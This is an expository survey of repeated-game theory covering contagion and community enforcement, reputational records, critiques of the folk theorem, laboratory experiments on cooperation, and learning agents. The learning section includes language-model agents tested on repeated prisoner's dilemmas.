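Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a group can cooperate even when each member knows only his own experience. Under the contagion strategy, a player cooperates until he or a partner defects in one of his matches, and after that he defects against everyone.

Suppose player 1 in a group of ten defects in round one. His partner then starts defecting too, so two players defect in round two. With probability 1/9 they meet each other and the number stays at two. Otherwise each meets a cooperator, and four players defect in round three. From four, the number stays the same with probability 5%, rises to six with probability 57% and reaches eight with probability 38%. The expected numbers of defectors in rounds one to six are 1, 2, 3.8, 6.3, 8.7 and 9.7, and the whole group takes 4.7 rounds on average to turn to defection.

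Camera and Gioffré (2014), in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria*, reduce the payoff calculation to the rate at which a defector expects to meet cooperators in the rest of the game. At δ = 0.9, player 1's rate is 0.28. He gets 3 from each cooperator and 1 from each defector, so he averages 1 + 2 × 0.28, or about 1.55, which is less than the 2 he would have gotten by cooperating.

The same method gives the lowest δ at which nobody wants to start a contagion in the running game:

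| Players | Each pair punishes separately (identities known) | Contagion (anonymous) |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **4** | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| **10** | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| **100** | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| **1,000** | 0.999 | 0.93 |

Players need less patience to sustain cooperation through the threat of contagion because the number of defectors can nearly double each round at first. Defection takes only three or four more rounds to spread through a group ten times as large.

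### Why a victim might keep quiet

These thresholds deter the first defection, but its victims must also be willing to defect against their later partners. Pei's slides on community enforcement, *Lecture 16* (2023), explain why they may not be. A player who meets a defector in round one knows that hardly anyone else has started defecting. By continuing to cooperate, she slows the spread of defection and leaves more cooperators to meet later.

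In the group of ten, suppose this victim meets a cooperator in round two. If she defects, four players will defect in round three, compared with three if she cooperates once and defects from then on. Even if she is extremely patient, slowing the spread of defection this way lets her meet only about 0.41 more cooperators over the rest of the game. Each is worth 2 more to her than a defector, so she gains about 0.82 later but gives up 1 today. She therefore defects, and contagion is an equilibrium.

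A weaker temptation to defect can make victims unwilling to carry out the punishment. If a lone defector gets 2.25 instead of 3, a victim gains only 0.25 by defecting against a cooperator, while slowing the spread of defection is worth about 0.51 to her. Cooperating also carries a 1 in 9 risk of meeting the other defector and losing 1, but a very patient victim still prefers it. If others expect this, the threat behind the contagion strategy is no longer credible.

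Kandori restores the incentive by increasing the loss from cooperating with a defector. In the example with 2.25, a lone cooperator would have to get about 2.1 less than under mutual defection, instead of 1 less. In a group of a hundred, the loss would have to be about 26, because the victim is much less likely to meet the other defector. Pei calls such losses implausible for large groups.

In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994), Glenn Ellison found a remedy that works in every prisoner's dilemma by making the punishment milder. After each round, all players see the same random draw, and with some probability it triggers an amnesty that returns everyone to cooperation. Ellison sets this probability so that a player is exactly indifferent about starting a contagion.

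Once a contagion has begun, one more defector does less harm, since many of the players he would cause to defect will meet another defector anyway. So a player who is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when everyone else cooperates strictly prefers to defect when someone has already defected. In the example with 2.25 and δ = 0.99, the amnesty must occur with probability 44% in each round. A victim then gains only about 0.16 by slowing the spread, less than the 0.25 he gains by defecting.

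### What a single mistake costs

Kandori thought such norms might be rare because contagion is fragile. One accidental defection permanently ends cooperation in the whole group, and the punishment falls on people who did nothing wrong.

Ellison's amnesty limits this damage. In the running game with ten players, the probability of an amnesty can be 12% per round at δ = 0.9, so a mistake leads to about seven rounds of punishment on average. At δ = 0.99, the probability can be 20%, and the average falls to about four rounds. If mistakes are rare and independent, patient players still get nearly the full payoff from cooperation.

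The players can also do without a public draw by splitting the game into interleaved games. Bhaskar and Obara borrowed this method from Ellison for private signals. At δ = 0.99, ten players can run about twenty such games. A mistake permanently ends cooperation, but only in the game where it occurs. Cooperation still ends eventually, but slowly enough that very patient players lose little when mistakes are rare.

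### From the prisoner's dilemma to a folk theorem

Contagion relies on a special feature of the prisoner's dilemma, which is that punishing someone pays at once. Pei gives an example without this feature. Sellers choose high or low effort and buyers decide whether to trust them. The payoffs, with the seller's first, are:

| | Buyer trusts | Buyer does not trust |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
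| **Low effort** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A buyer who has been cheated once will meet a different seller in the next round, and that seller will almost certainly make a high effort. She gets 1 if she trusts him and 0 if she doesn't, so she will not punish him for the first seller's cheating.

In *Enforcing social norms*, Deb and González-Díaz (2019) solve this by delaying punishment. In Pei's summary, play begins with a long phase of high effort and trust, during which cheated buyers do nothing. In a second phase, all sellers exert low effort while buyers who have never been cheated continue to trust them. High effort and trust then return permanently. A cheated buyer starts refusing to trust when the second phase begins, because refusing then saves her a loss of 1. She also believes that the cheating began in the first round and has reached many others by then, so continuing to trust would do little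 to stop it. If the community is large enough and the players are patient enough, they can get arbitrarily close to any feasible payoffs that both sides prefer to those of a strict equilibrium of the stage game.

A year later, Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved a full folk theorem in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching*. They showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain essentially all feasible and individually rational payoffs, including unequal ones. Their only restriction on the stage game is full dimensionality, the condition that Fudenberg and Maskin used for three or more players. Some pairs may meet more often than others, and the players need no records, messages or shared random draws because they can pass information through their actions.

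The theorem fixes the size of the group and lets patience grow. It also assumes that every player is rational, and Ellison suspected that this assumption mattered more than the assumption that players make no mistakes. An amnesty is useless against a player who always defects, because he restarts the contagion in the next round.

### A few players who always defect

In *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) assume that each player has a small independent probability ε of being such a "bad type". Under the contagion strategy, very patient players in a group of N keep only (1 − ε)ᴺ of the gains from cooperation, the probability that the group contains no bad types. With ε = 1%, that is 90% for ten players, 37% for a hundred and almost nothing for a thousand.

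For any fixed ε, cooperation in an anonymous group vanishes as the group grows, whatever strategies the players use and however patient they are. Because the number of defectors is uncertain, one more defector changes too little for the others to deter him. Smaller groups sustain cooperation more easily but offer fewer opportunities to trade. If those opportunities grow in proportion to group size, the best size under contagion strategies is about 1/ε, or a hundred players when ε is 1%.

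Recognising one another helps players less than one might expect. If they are patient enough, they can use a separate grim trigger for each pair, so that a bad type harms only his own matches. But as the table showed, this needs extreme patience in a large group. To cooperate with less patience, players would have to learn who the bad types are, and each gets only one observation per round. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that with bad types, cooperation is impossible if (1 − δ)√N is large. When everyone is rational but defects by mistake with a fixed probability, it is impossible if (1 − δ)N^(1/4) is large. Without bad types or mistakes, contagion deters the first defection as long as (1 − δ) log N is small.

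Communication almost restores that last condition. In the simplest version, each player keeps a blacklist of players she believes have cheated a rational player, exchanges lists with her partner before they act, and defects if her partner is on her list. News about a defector then spreads as fast as a contagion, but only the defector is punished. These blacklists form an approximate equilibrium, and a more complicated construction gives an exact one. When a group grows from ten thousand to a million, staying within the limit requires 1 − δ to shrink by a factor of at least ten if players can't communicate, but by only about a third if they can.

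### Labels and records

A society can also give each player a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that carries information about their past behaviour. Kandori's second main result is a folk theorem for groups in which partners can see each other's labels, which change by a known rule. Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Andrew Postlewaite studied similar social statuses in 1995.

The penance equilibrium of the last section works as such a rule if the label shows whether a player is in good standing. A cheater then does his round of penance with his next partner instead of the victim. The incentives are the same as with two players, so in the running game the rule needs a δ of only 1/2, whatever the size of the group. A mistake leads to one round of penance, and no innocent player suffers.

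Standing labels are hard to keep correct. To judge whether a defection was justified, a player has to know the victim's standing, which depends on how she treated her earlier partners, what their standing was, and so on. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky object in *Indirect reciprocity with simple records* that models of standing are not robust because they require this information.

First-order records avoid this by listing only a player's own past actions, but then a player who has punished a cheater looks like a cheater himself. Satoru Takahashi showed in 2010 that players can still cooperate if they are indifferent between cooperating and defecting. In the running game, each player can apply generous tit-for-tat to the new partner's previous action. At δ = 0.9, forgiving 4/9 of defections leaves everyone indifferent, just as it does between two fixed partners.

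Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin found in 2018 that a few committed defectors can undermine such cooperation. It fails if a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector. If the reverse is true, the committed defectors can even help sustain cooperation, because a partner's past defection then suggests that he will defect again, which gives a player a reason to punish him.

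Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, require strict incentives, so no player is indifferent between actions. They also require that two matched players never settle on an outcome when another equilibrium of their current encounter would be better for both. Under these requirements, first-order records can support full cooperation in some prisoner's dilemmas but no cooperation in others.

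The running game allows no cooperation, because defecting gains 1 and affects the player's record the same way whether the partner cooperates or defects. A player who strictly prefers to cooperate with a reputable partner therefore also strictly prefers to cooperate with a disreputable one, and nobody punishes defectors. For cooperation to survive, defecting has to gain more against a defector than against a cooperator, a property called supermodularity. Clark and colleagues find that this is enough if the game is also "mild", meaning that the temptation to exploit a cooperator is limited. Otherwise the property has to hold in a stronger form, and some players must have records that lead them to cooperate with everyone.

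The restriction disappears if a player's record can also reflect what the partner did in the same match. Clark and colleagues show that such records can support any action that gives players strictly more than their minmax payoff. A record of both actions shows whether a player who defected did so against a cooperator or a defector, so nobody has to trace anyone's earlier partners.

### Names that players can replace

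Records do much less to sustain cooperation if a player with a bad one can come back under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, study this problem with the internet in mind. In their solution, newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players.

In the running example, suppose each player stays for another round with probability δ = 0.9, and newcomers replace those who leave. When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer has to cooperate while the established player defects. In all other pairs, both players cooperate. An established player who cheats and returns under a new name gains 1 in the current round but loses about 1.7 in the next by becoming a newcomer again, so cheating leaves the player worse off.

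Honest newcomers face the same dues, since nobody can tell them from returning cheaters. One player in ten is new, and a newcomer paired with an established player gets a combined payoff of 3 instead of 4, so the average payoff per player falls from 2 to 1.91. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with finite lives and occasional mistakes, no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than one with dues. They discuss entry fees, which make it safe to trust newcomers but keep out people who would gain little from joining. They also propose free pseudonyms that each person can obtain only once.

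Even without records of past behavior, partners who stay together can build up trust gradually, so that a cheater has to start again at a low level with somebody new. Ghosh and Ray (2023), in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, point out that two new partners would both like to skip the slow start, which would remove the punishment that deters cheating in other partnerships. This is the renegotiation problem again. But if neither partner knows how patient the other is, both want to start cautiously, and this protects cooperation in the rest of the society.

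### Experiments with strangers

Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation among Strangers under the Shadow of the Future*, studied groups of four people who formed new pairs in every round, with a 95% chance of another round. Full cooperation was an equilibrium in all the treatments. Participants sustained cooperation even when anonymous, and some ways of monitoring and punishing others raised it significantly. But most participants punished selectively, whereas contagion requires them to defect against everyone.

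John Duffy and Jack Ochs got a less hopeful result in the same year. They used the running game with its payoffs multiplied by ten and a 90% chance of another round. Participants who kept the same partner developed a norm of cooperation with experience, but those who changed partners at random did not, even when they received more information about their opponents. Contagion would have been an equilibrium at that δ even for a hundred players. Part of the difference may be due to Duffy and Ochs's larger groups, since any two people in Camera and Casari's groups met every third round on average.

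## If almost any outcome is an equilibrium, what do the theorems predict?

In the running game, the folk theorem allows a wide range of payoffs. Exactly half of the feasible region, by area, gives both players at least the minmax payoff of 1. Players with a shared random draw can sustain every point in that half when δ is at least 1/2, including permanent defection, equal cooperation and the lopsided bargain worth (1.1, 2.45).

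Watching the players does not narrow down the possible equilibria much either. Suppose player 2 exploits player 1 for ten straight rounds. They may be in an equilibrium in which both cooperate from round eleven on and any departure triggers permanent defection. Player 1's discounted average payoff is 2δ¹⁰, and if δ is above about 0.933, this is more than he would get by defecting. Any other finite record of play is also consistent with some equilibrium if the players are patient enough.

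Economists have complained about this for decades. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, quote Jean Tirole, who called the multiplicity "an embarrassment of riches", and Fudenberg and Maskin, who found the theory "somewhat disappointing". The criticism combines three complaints:

- A theory that allows almost everything predicts almost nothing.
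- The theorems do not explain how players come to expect the same equilibrium. If player 1 uses grim trigger while player 2 always defects, each is following a strategy from some equilibrium, but player 1 averages only δ.
- They give no reason to expect a good outcome, since (1, 1) is as much an equilibrium as (2, 2).

The economist Herbert Gintis objected that the folk theorem proves that cooperative equilibria exist without showing how self-interested players would find one or stay near it. In his view, they need a social norm to coordinate who plays which part, and rationality alone does not supply one.

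The economist Ken Binmore defends the theorem as a description of the possible social contracts. Each equilibrium is an arrangement that a society could sustain without outside enforcement, and he argues that norms of fairness evolved because they help people settle on one of them.

Binmore and Gintis both rely on norms to solve the coordination problem. Binmore's defence also limits the theorem to identifying the stable contracts, and leaves the choice among them to a theory of fairness. That choice looks easy in the running example, because any efficient rule that treats the players alike selects (2, 2). Other economists have tried to reduce the set of equilibria itself.

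### Fixing the players' patience

The theorems describe what happens as δ approaches 1, but actual players have a fixed δ, for which the theory makes predictions that can turn out to be wrong. In the running game, it predicts that players will not cooperate if δ is below 1/2. This threshold depends on the payoffs, so a small change in them can determine whether cooperation is an equilibrium.

Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), tested this with 390 students. A participant rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game went on, with a continuation probability δ of 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In both of his prisoner's dilemmas, a lone defector got 100 points and a lone cooperator got 10. Each player got 65 points for mutual cooperation and 35 for mutual defection in the first game, and 75 and 45 in the second. Cooperation therefore needs a δ of about 0.54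 in the first game and 0.45 in the second.

At δ = 1/2, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds in the first game and 19% in the second. When players met only once, mutual cooperation was no more common in the second game than in the first.

Dal Bó also ran games of exactly one, two or four rounds, matching the average lengths of the games that ended at random. In the first round, 46% of choices were cooperative when the game had a 3/4 chance of continuing, compared with 35% when it had exactly four rounds. By the fourth round the figures were 35% and 11%. So the possibility of further rounds mattered, not just the number of rounds. There was little support for one finer prediction. At δ = 1/2, only the first game has equilibria in which one player cooperates while the other defects, but such rounds were not significantly more common in that game.

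These results support the theory's claims about what players cannot sustain, but not the assumption that players will cooperate whenever they can. Even in the second game, mutual cooperation occurred in only one round in five.

### Making complicated strategies costly

Dilip Abreu and Ariel Rubinstein assumed in 1988 that players prefer simple strategies. Each player chooses a machine with a finite number of internal states, and if two machines earn the same payoff, the player takes the one with fewer states.

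Grim trigger needs one state for cooperating and one for punishing. Two players using grim trigger never reach the punishing state, so either would do better to drop it and cooperate unconditionally. The other player would then defect. Cooperation therefore survives only if the players use their punishing states at some point.

They can do this by starting with the punishment. Suppose both players in the running game defect for two rounds and then cooperate, returning to the start after any deviation. Each machine needs three states and uses all of them. This is an equilibrium for any δ above about 0.618, with an average payoff of 1 + δ², or 1.81 at δ = 0.9.

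Abreu and Rubinstein showed that if one player takes the same action in two periods of an equilibrium, the other player must also take the same action in both. Play in a prisoner's dilemma can therefore combine mutual cooperation with mutual defection, or combine the two outcomes in which only one player cooperates, but no other combination is possible. In the running game, this shrinks the region of equilibrium payoffs to two crossing line segments, one from (1, 1) to (2, 2) and one from (1, 2) to (2, 1). This rules out the (1.1, 2.45) bargain, but permanent defection and near-perfect cooperation both remain.

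Even this depends on when players can simplify their strategies. If they could discard states during play, they would drop the punishing ones after round two, and the threat of punishment would disappear again. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, note that in this literature, whether players can reach an efficient outcome depends on the equilibrium concept.

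### Letting evolution choose

Evolution might favour efficient equilibria. Fudenberg and Maskin's 1990 result for populations whose members make rare mistakes supports this idea, and Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson reached a similar conclusion in 1992 for machines penalised for complexity. Newcomers can invade a population stuck in an inefficient equilibrium if they recognise one another by an unusual move, cooperate among themselves and otherwise behave like everyone else. They gain nothing by doing this in a population that already cooperates fully.

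Other evolutionary models give different answers. Oscar Volij found in 2002 that permanent defection was the only strategy to persist in the long run when random mutations kept disturbing a population of machines. Philip Johnson, David Levine and Wolfgang Pesendorfer studied a gift-giving game in which cooperation persists only if the gain from cooperating is larger than subgame perfection requires. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette, the surviving payoffs depend heavily on how a model defines evolutionary stability and counts complexity. Using evolution to choose among equilibria therefore requires choosing among models, although the gift-giving result does resemble what people do.

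### Taking turns to move

Roger Lagunoff and Akihiko Matsui showed in 1997 that the timing of moves can remove bad equilibria. Suppose two players each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and 0 if their choices differ. If they always choose simultaneously, both choosing B forever is an equilibrium at every δ, because a player who switches alone gets 0.

Now suppose they alternate, so that each choice stays in force for two rounds. Let m be the lowest average payoff that a player can get in equilibrium when it is her turn and the other is holding A. She can choose A too, which pays 2 now and puts the other player in the same position next round. Their payoffs are identical, so the future is worth at least m to both of them. Hence

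m ≥ 2(1 − δ) + δm,

which gives m ≥ 2. A player who faces B can therefore choose A, accept 0 for one round and count on 2 from then on. This averages 2δ, so for any δ above 1/2 the players will not stay at B.

The argument holds only when the players want the same thing. If the players alternate moves in the running example, permanent defection is still an equilibrium, and grim trigger still sustains cooperation when δ ≥ 1/2. In 2001, Kiho Yoon proved a folk theorem for games with alternating and other asynchronous moves that holds when the players' interests differ enough. Changing the timing of moves therefore solves the multiplicity problem in pure coordination games, but not in the dilemmas for which the folk theorem matters most.

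### Many players and noisy signals

In large groups with noisy signals, the folk theorem can fail. Edward Green (1980) and Hamid Sabourian (1990) proved such results for the limit as the group grows, and Pai and colleagues derived a bound for groups of any size.

They scale all stage payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and measure the noise by differential privacy, a standard that computer scientists developed to protect individuals in databases. The signals meet it if a change in one player's action multiplies the probability of any event by a factor of at most e^ε, give or take a small amount γ. Whatever punishment the others have planned, a deviation can then lower a player's expected continuation value by no more than about ε + γ. So in any round, the most a player could gain by switching to another action is

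η = δ/(1 − δ) × (ε + γ).

With δ = 0.9 and ε + γ = 0.001, η is 0.009. If defecting always gains a player 0.05, no player can cooperate with probability above 18% in any round. But at δ = 0.999, η is about 1 and the bound rules nothing out.

If players see a noisy count of how many chose each action, η falls almost in proportion to the number of players. It also falls, somewhat more slowly, in a version of Green and Porter's cartel with many firms. The bound therefore tightens as the group grows at a fixed δ, but enough patience makes it useless for a fixed group, so the prediction depends on whether the modeller fixes δ or the number of players.

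This reply gives the sharpest predictions of all, but in a prisoner's dilemma it does so by ruling out cooperation. Pai and colleagues point out that in other games the bound also usefully rules out repeated-game equilibria that are worse than any equilibrium of the stage game. If the stage game has several equilibria, the players still have to coordinate on one.

### The risk of cooperating alone

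The equilibrium threshold of 1/2 in the running game assumes that each player is certain the other will use grim trigger. A player who is unsure also has to consider what she loses if she cooperates and the other defects.

Suppose she considers only two strategies, grim trigger and permanent defection. Her average payoffs are:

| | Other uses grim trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 2 | δ |
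| **Always defect** | 3 − 2δ | 1 |

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten call a strategy risk dominant in such a game if it is the best response to an opponent who is equally likely to use either strategy. Matthias Blonski and Giancarlo Spagnolo applied this idea to repeated games. Grim trigger is risk dominant here if

2 + δ ≥ (3 − 2δ) + 1,

which means δ ≥ 2/3. Between 1/2 and 2/3, cooperation is an equilibrium, but a player who thinks the odds are even should defect.

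More generally, she should cooperate if she believes that the other player uses grim trigger with probability at least (1 − δ)/δ. This threshold is 1 at δ = 1/2, 1/3 at δ = 3/4 and 1/9 at δ = 0.9. Economists call the range of beliefs below the threshold the basin of attraction of permanent defection. Replacing grim trigger with tit-for-tat would not change this range, because the two strategies do equally well against permanent defection.

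For other prisoner's dilemmas, let g be what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator and ℓ what she loses by cooperating with a defector, both measured as multiples of the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. The equilibrium threshold is g/(1 + g), and the risk-dominance threshold is (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ). Only the risk-dominance threshold depends on ℓ. In the running game, g and ℓ are both 1.

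### What people do with experience

Dal Bó and Fréchette tested these thresholds in 2011 with 266 students, who each played between 23 and 77 repeated games with changing partners. A lone defector got 50 points, a lone cooperator 12, and two defectors 25 each. The reward for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48. The table shows how often players cooperated in the first round, averaged over all their games.

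| Reward for mutual cooperation | 32 | 40 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium threshold** | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| **Risk-dominance threshold** | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| **Cooperation at δ = 1/2** | 10% | 19% | 39% |
| **Cooperation at δ = 3/4** | 26% | 61% | 85% |

Cooperation was an equilibrium in five of the six treatments. In all five, the players could have sustained every feasible and individually rational payoff, and mutual cooperation was renegotiation-proof under most definitions. Neither fact explains why cooperation ranged from 19% to 85%.

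Risk dominance explains more of the difference, especially as players gained experience. Where cooperation was risk dominant, first-round cooperation rose from 47% in the early games to 71% in later ones. Where it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, it fell from 31% to 22%, and where it was not an equilibrium, it fell from 29% to about 6%. But cooperation still declined in three of the nine sessions where it was risk dominant. It reached high levels in every session only in the treatment with the highest reward and the higher δ.

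The 2016 survey, whose final version appeared in 2018, pools data on 2,415 participants from 15 papers. In their seventh repeated game, 49% of participants began by cooperating where cooperation was an equilibrium, and 14% where it was not. The share was 56% where cooperation was risk dominant and 16% where it was not. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, it was about as rare as in games played only once. Two-thirds of the choices come from papers that Dal Bó and Fréchette worked on, but they report that the main results hold without those papers.

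Two treatments in the survey, both with δ = 3/4, show the difference between the thresholds. In the running game with rescaled payoffs, cooperation was risk dominant, and an estimated 30% of participants always defected. When g and ℓ were both 2, cooperation was still an equilibrium (the threshold is 2/3) but no longer risk dominant (the threshold is 4/5), and the estimate was 64%. In a third treatment with the same δ, g was 1 but ℓ was 8, and cooperation was very low even though the equilibrium threshold was 1/2, as in the running game.

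People also use far fewer strategies than the theory allows. Permanent defection, grim trigger and tit-for-tat accounted for most play in 15 of the 17 treatments for which the survey reports strategies. This fits the idea that players value simplicity, but not Abreu and Rubinstein's version of it, in which neither grim trigger nor tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation.

People respond more to δ as they gain experience, which helps explain why early experiments, in which people played only one repeated game, found little effect of repetition. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases first-round cooperation by 13 percentage points in a person's first game and by 61 points in the fifteenth. Luck also matters, because a player whose last partner began by cooperating was 12 points more likely to cooperate with the next one. Two groups facing identical payoffs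 can therefore develop different rates of cooperation if their initial beliefs are close to the edge of the basin.

### Removing the doubt

If uncertainty about others discourages cooperation, larger groups should find it harder to cooperate. Suppose that to cooperate, a player must be at least one-third sure that everyone else will too, as in the running game at δ = 3/4. A single partner must then cooperate with probability at least 0.33, while three partners who choose independently must each cooperate with probability at least 0.69.

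*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Vespa, Weidman and Wilson, 2021) varied both the payoffs and the number of players. In two comparisons it changed both so that their effects should cancel out, and cooperation over the course of the game stayed about the same, as predicted. The measure of strategic uncertainty was less accurate for first-round choices, so it seems better at predicting whether players will succeed in cooperating than whether they will try.

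They then let players chat before the game, in a treatment where ongoing cooperation had been below 1%. It rose to 80%, although the payoffs and δ were unchanged. The risk-dominance threshold thus predicts cooperation only among players who have to guess one another's intentions. But when Vespa and colleagues changed δ so that cooperation was only just an equilibrium, chatting no longer led to successful cooperation.

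## Do learning agents reach the equilibria that the theorems describe?

The folk theorems show that equilibria exist, but not how to compute one efficiently or how players would come to play it. Unlike people who can talk beforehand, learning algorithms usually have to rely on the record of play alone.

### Computing an equilibrium

For two players, repetition makes an equilibrium easier to find. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that under standard assumptions about computational complexity, no algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium of every two-player one-round game in a reasonable time. In the early 2000s, Michael Littman and Peter Stone found an efficient method for repeated games in which the players care only about their long-run average payoffs. Their method follows the folk theorem: it computes each player's minmax payoff, looks for a repeating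 pattern of actions that gives both players more, and adds a punishment just long enough to deter deviations. The minmax is easy to compute with two players because the punisher is in effect playing a zero-sum game, which linear programming can solve.

With three players, two punishers have to randomise independently against the third, and computing their best joint punishment becomes hard. Christian Borgs and co-authors showed in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2008) that finding any equilibrium of the repeated game, even an approximate one, is also hard. They start with a two-player one-round game and add a third player, who names one of the other two and an alternative action. The named player pays the third player whatever that player would have gained by switching to the alternative. Payoffs sum to zero, and each player can secure at least 0 by responding well, so in equilibrium everyone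 averages exactly 0. The two original players must then be close to an equilibrium of their own game in most rounds, since otherwise the third player could profit. An efficient method for three-player repeated games would therefore also solve two-player one-round games.

Borgs and co-authors concluded that in games with three or more players, no computationally efficient learning rule can always be a best reply to itself. Their result concerns the worst case. In a prisoner's dilemma with any number of players, for example, always defecting is a best reply when everyone else always defects.

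Joseph Halpern, Rafael Pass and Lior Seeman replied in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2014) that the players' computing power is limited too. If players can remember earlier rounds and cannot break standard encryption, two punishers can use their public moves to share a secret random sequence. They can then coordinate their actions without the third player being able to predict them. The punishers therefore act as a single opponent, which again makes an approximate equilibrium easy to find.

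### Learning by forming beliefs

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved the best-known positive result on learning. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule and always plays a best reply. If the beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that no player rules out anything that can happen, the players' forecasts become accurate and play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

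The theorem does not determine which equilibrium they reach. Suppose that in the running game at δ = 0.9, each player believes that the other uses either grim trigger or permanent defection. Cooperating is then worthwhile if the probability of grim trigger is at least 1/9. If both players initially assign it a probability of 0.2, they cooperate, and after one round each is certain that the other uses grim trigger. If both assign it 0.1, they defect forever, and after one round each is certain that the other always defects. If one assigns it 0.2 and the other 0.1, the first player cooperates alone for one round, and then both defect. The beliefs contain a grain of truth in all three cases.

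The assumption is hard to satisfy because a player's beliefs must allow for what the other will do, while the other is choosing a best reply to his own beliefs. John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that players often cannot both learn and respond optimally if they must do so after every possible history. Thomas Norman showed in 2022 that this conflict largely disappears if they need to do so only along the path that play actually takes. The exceptions are what he calls MM* games, in which every player would get less than the minmax by fixing a single action and letting the others reply to it. Rock-paper-scissors is an MM* game, but the running example is not, because a player who commits to defecting still gets 1.

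*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) adapts these results to language models, which choose their words partly at random and do not reliably maximise anything. Kang's agent draws one hypothesis about the other player from its current beliefs and plays a best reply to that hypothesis alone. If payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most the probability that two such draws would differ. This probability is 18% when the agent puts 90% on grim trigger and 10% on permanent defection, and it shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain.

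Kang proves that such agents eventually play close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The result requires that the agents see all actions, that the game is not MM*, and that each agent carries out the plan it has selected. Each agent must also choose from a finite set of hypotheses that includes the other's actual strategy and, as evidence accumulates, rule out every hypothesis that would call for a different plan.

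The result depends heavily on the menu assumption. The other agent's "strategy" here is its complete rule for choosing actions, including how it learns and samples, so two independently built systems would need to have each other's rules on their lists from the start. This assumption largely avoids the difficulty that Nachbar identified instead of solving it.

### Planning and one-step reasoning

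An agent can also reason one step at a time, predicting the other player's next action and choosing the best reply to it. Kang shows that, under similar assumptions, such agents settle into an equilibrium of the stage game. In the running game they defect from the first round, because defecting is the best reply to whichever action they predict.

Kang tested the difference with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open language model, playing against copies of itself in five games. They were a prisoner's dilemma, a coordination game, a game of price promotions, a game in which a helper supports someone who may shirk, and a game between a buyer and a seller who knows the quality of the goods. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds, after which it continued with probability 75% each time. The model either chose an action directly, with its reasoning switched off, or predicted the other's next action first,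 or planned ahead by the sampling method. Twenty runs of each combination gave these results for rounds 190 to 200:

| | Direct choice | One-step prediction | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any equilibrium action** | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 100% | 100% |
| **Prescribed cooperative path** | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| **Prescribed path, payoffs unknown** | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

The first row counts both mutual defection and mutual cooperation as success in the prisoner's dilemma. For the other two rows, the prompt described one cooperative arrangement, including its punishments, and told the model to expect the other player to follow it. In the last row, the players also had to infer their payoffs from noisy private observations.

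The contrast supports the claim that one-step reasoning cannot sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards. It is weaker evidence that language models can find such cooperation themselves, since the prompt named the path to follow. Qwen also did only part of the planning. It picked a label for the other player's strategy from a list, and a program then simulated candidate replies and selected the one with the highest payoff. The scores measure only whether play stayed on the path, not whether the agents would have carried out the punishments.

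### Learners without regret

Many learning algorithms raise the probability of actions that have done well, without forming beliefs about strategies. Computer scientists often judge such an algorithm by its regret, which is the average payoff the best single action in hindsight would have earned minus the average payoff the algorithm got. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret vanishes over time whatever the other players do.

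In the standard model that Hartline reviews, an action affects only the current round. If all players in this model use no-regret algorithms, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium of the stage game. In such an equilibrium, the players' actions may be correlated, but no player would gain by playing one fixed action in every round instead.

In the running game, this means that learners end up defecting. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns exactly 1 point more than cooperating, so a learner's regret equals the share of rounds in which it cooperated. One standard algorithm, exponential weights, can keep expected regret below about 0.05 over 10,000 rounds, so it cooperates in at most about 5% of them on average. With a faster learning rate, at which an action's weight doubles for every 3 points it would have earned, the odds in favour of defection reach 1,024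 to 1 after 30 rounds.

A no-regret learner playing against tit-for-tat ends up defecting and getting about 1 per round, even though it would get 2 by always cooperating. A player who always cooperates has a regret of 1, because the calculation assumes that the other player would have cooperated even if that player had defected. Regret in this form leaves out the effect of a player's action today on the other player's action tomorrow, and every folk theorem depends on that effect.

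### What Q-learners can learn

Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, takes the future into account. The learner keeps a table with an estimate for each action in each situation, and after every round it moves the relevant estimate towards

payoff now + δ × the highest estimate in the new situation.

The learning agent usually picks the action with the highest estimated value, but occasionally tries one at random. For a single learner in a stable environment, the estimates converge to the right values. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this reasoning applies to games only if the other players' strategies stay fixed, so it fails when they are learning too.

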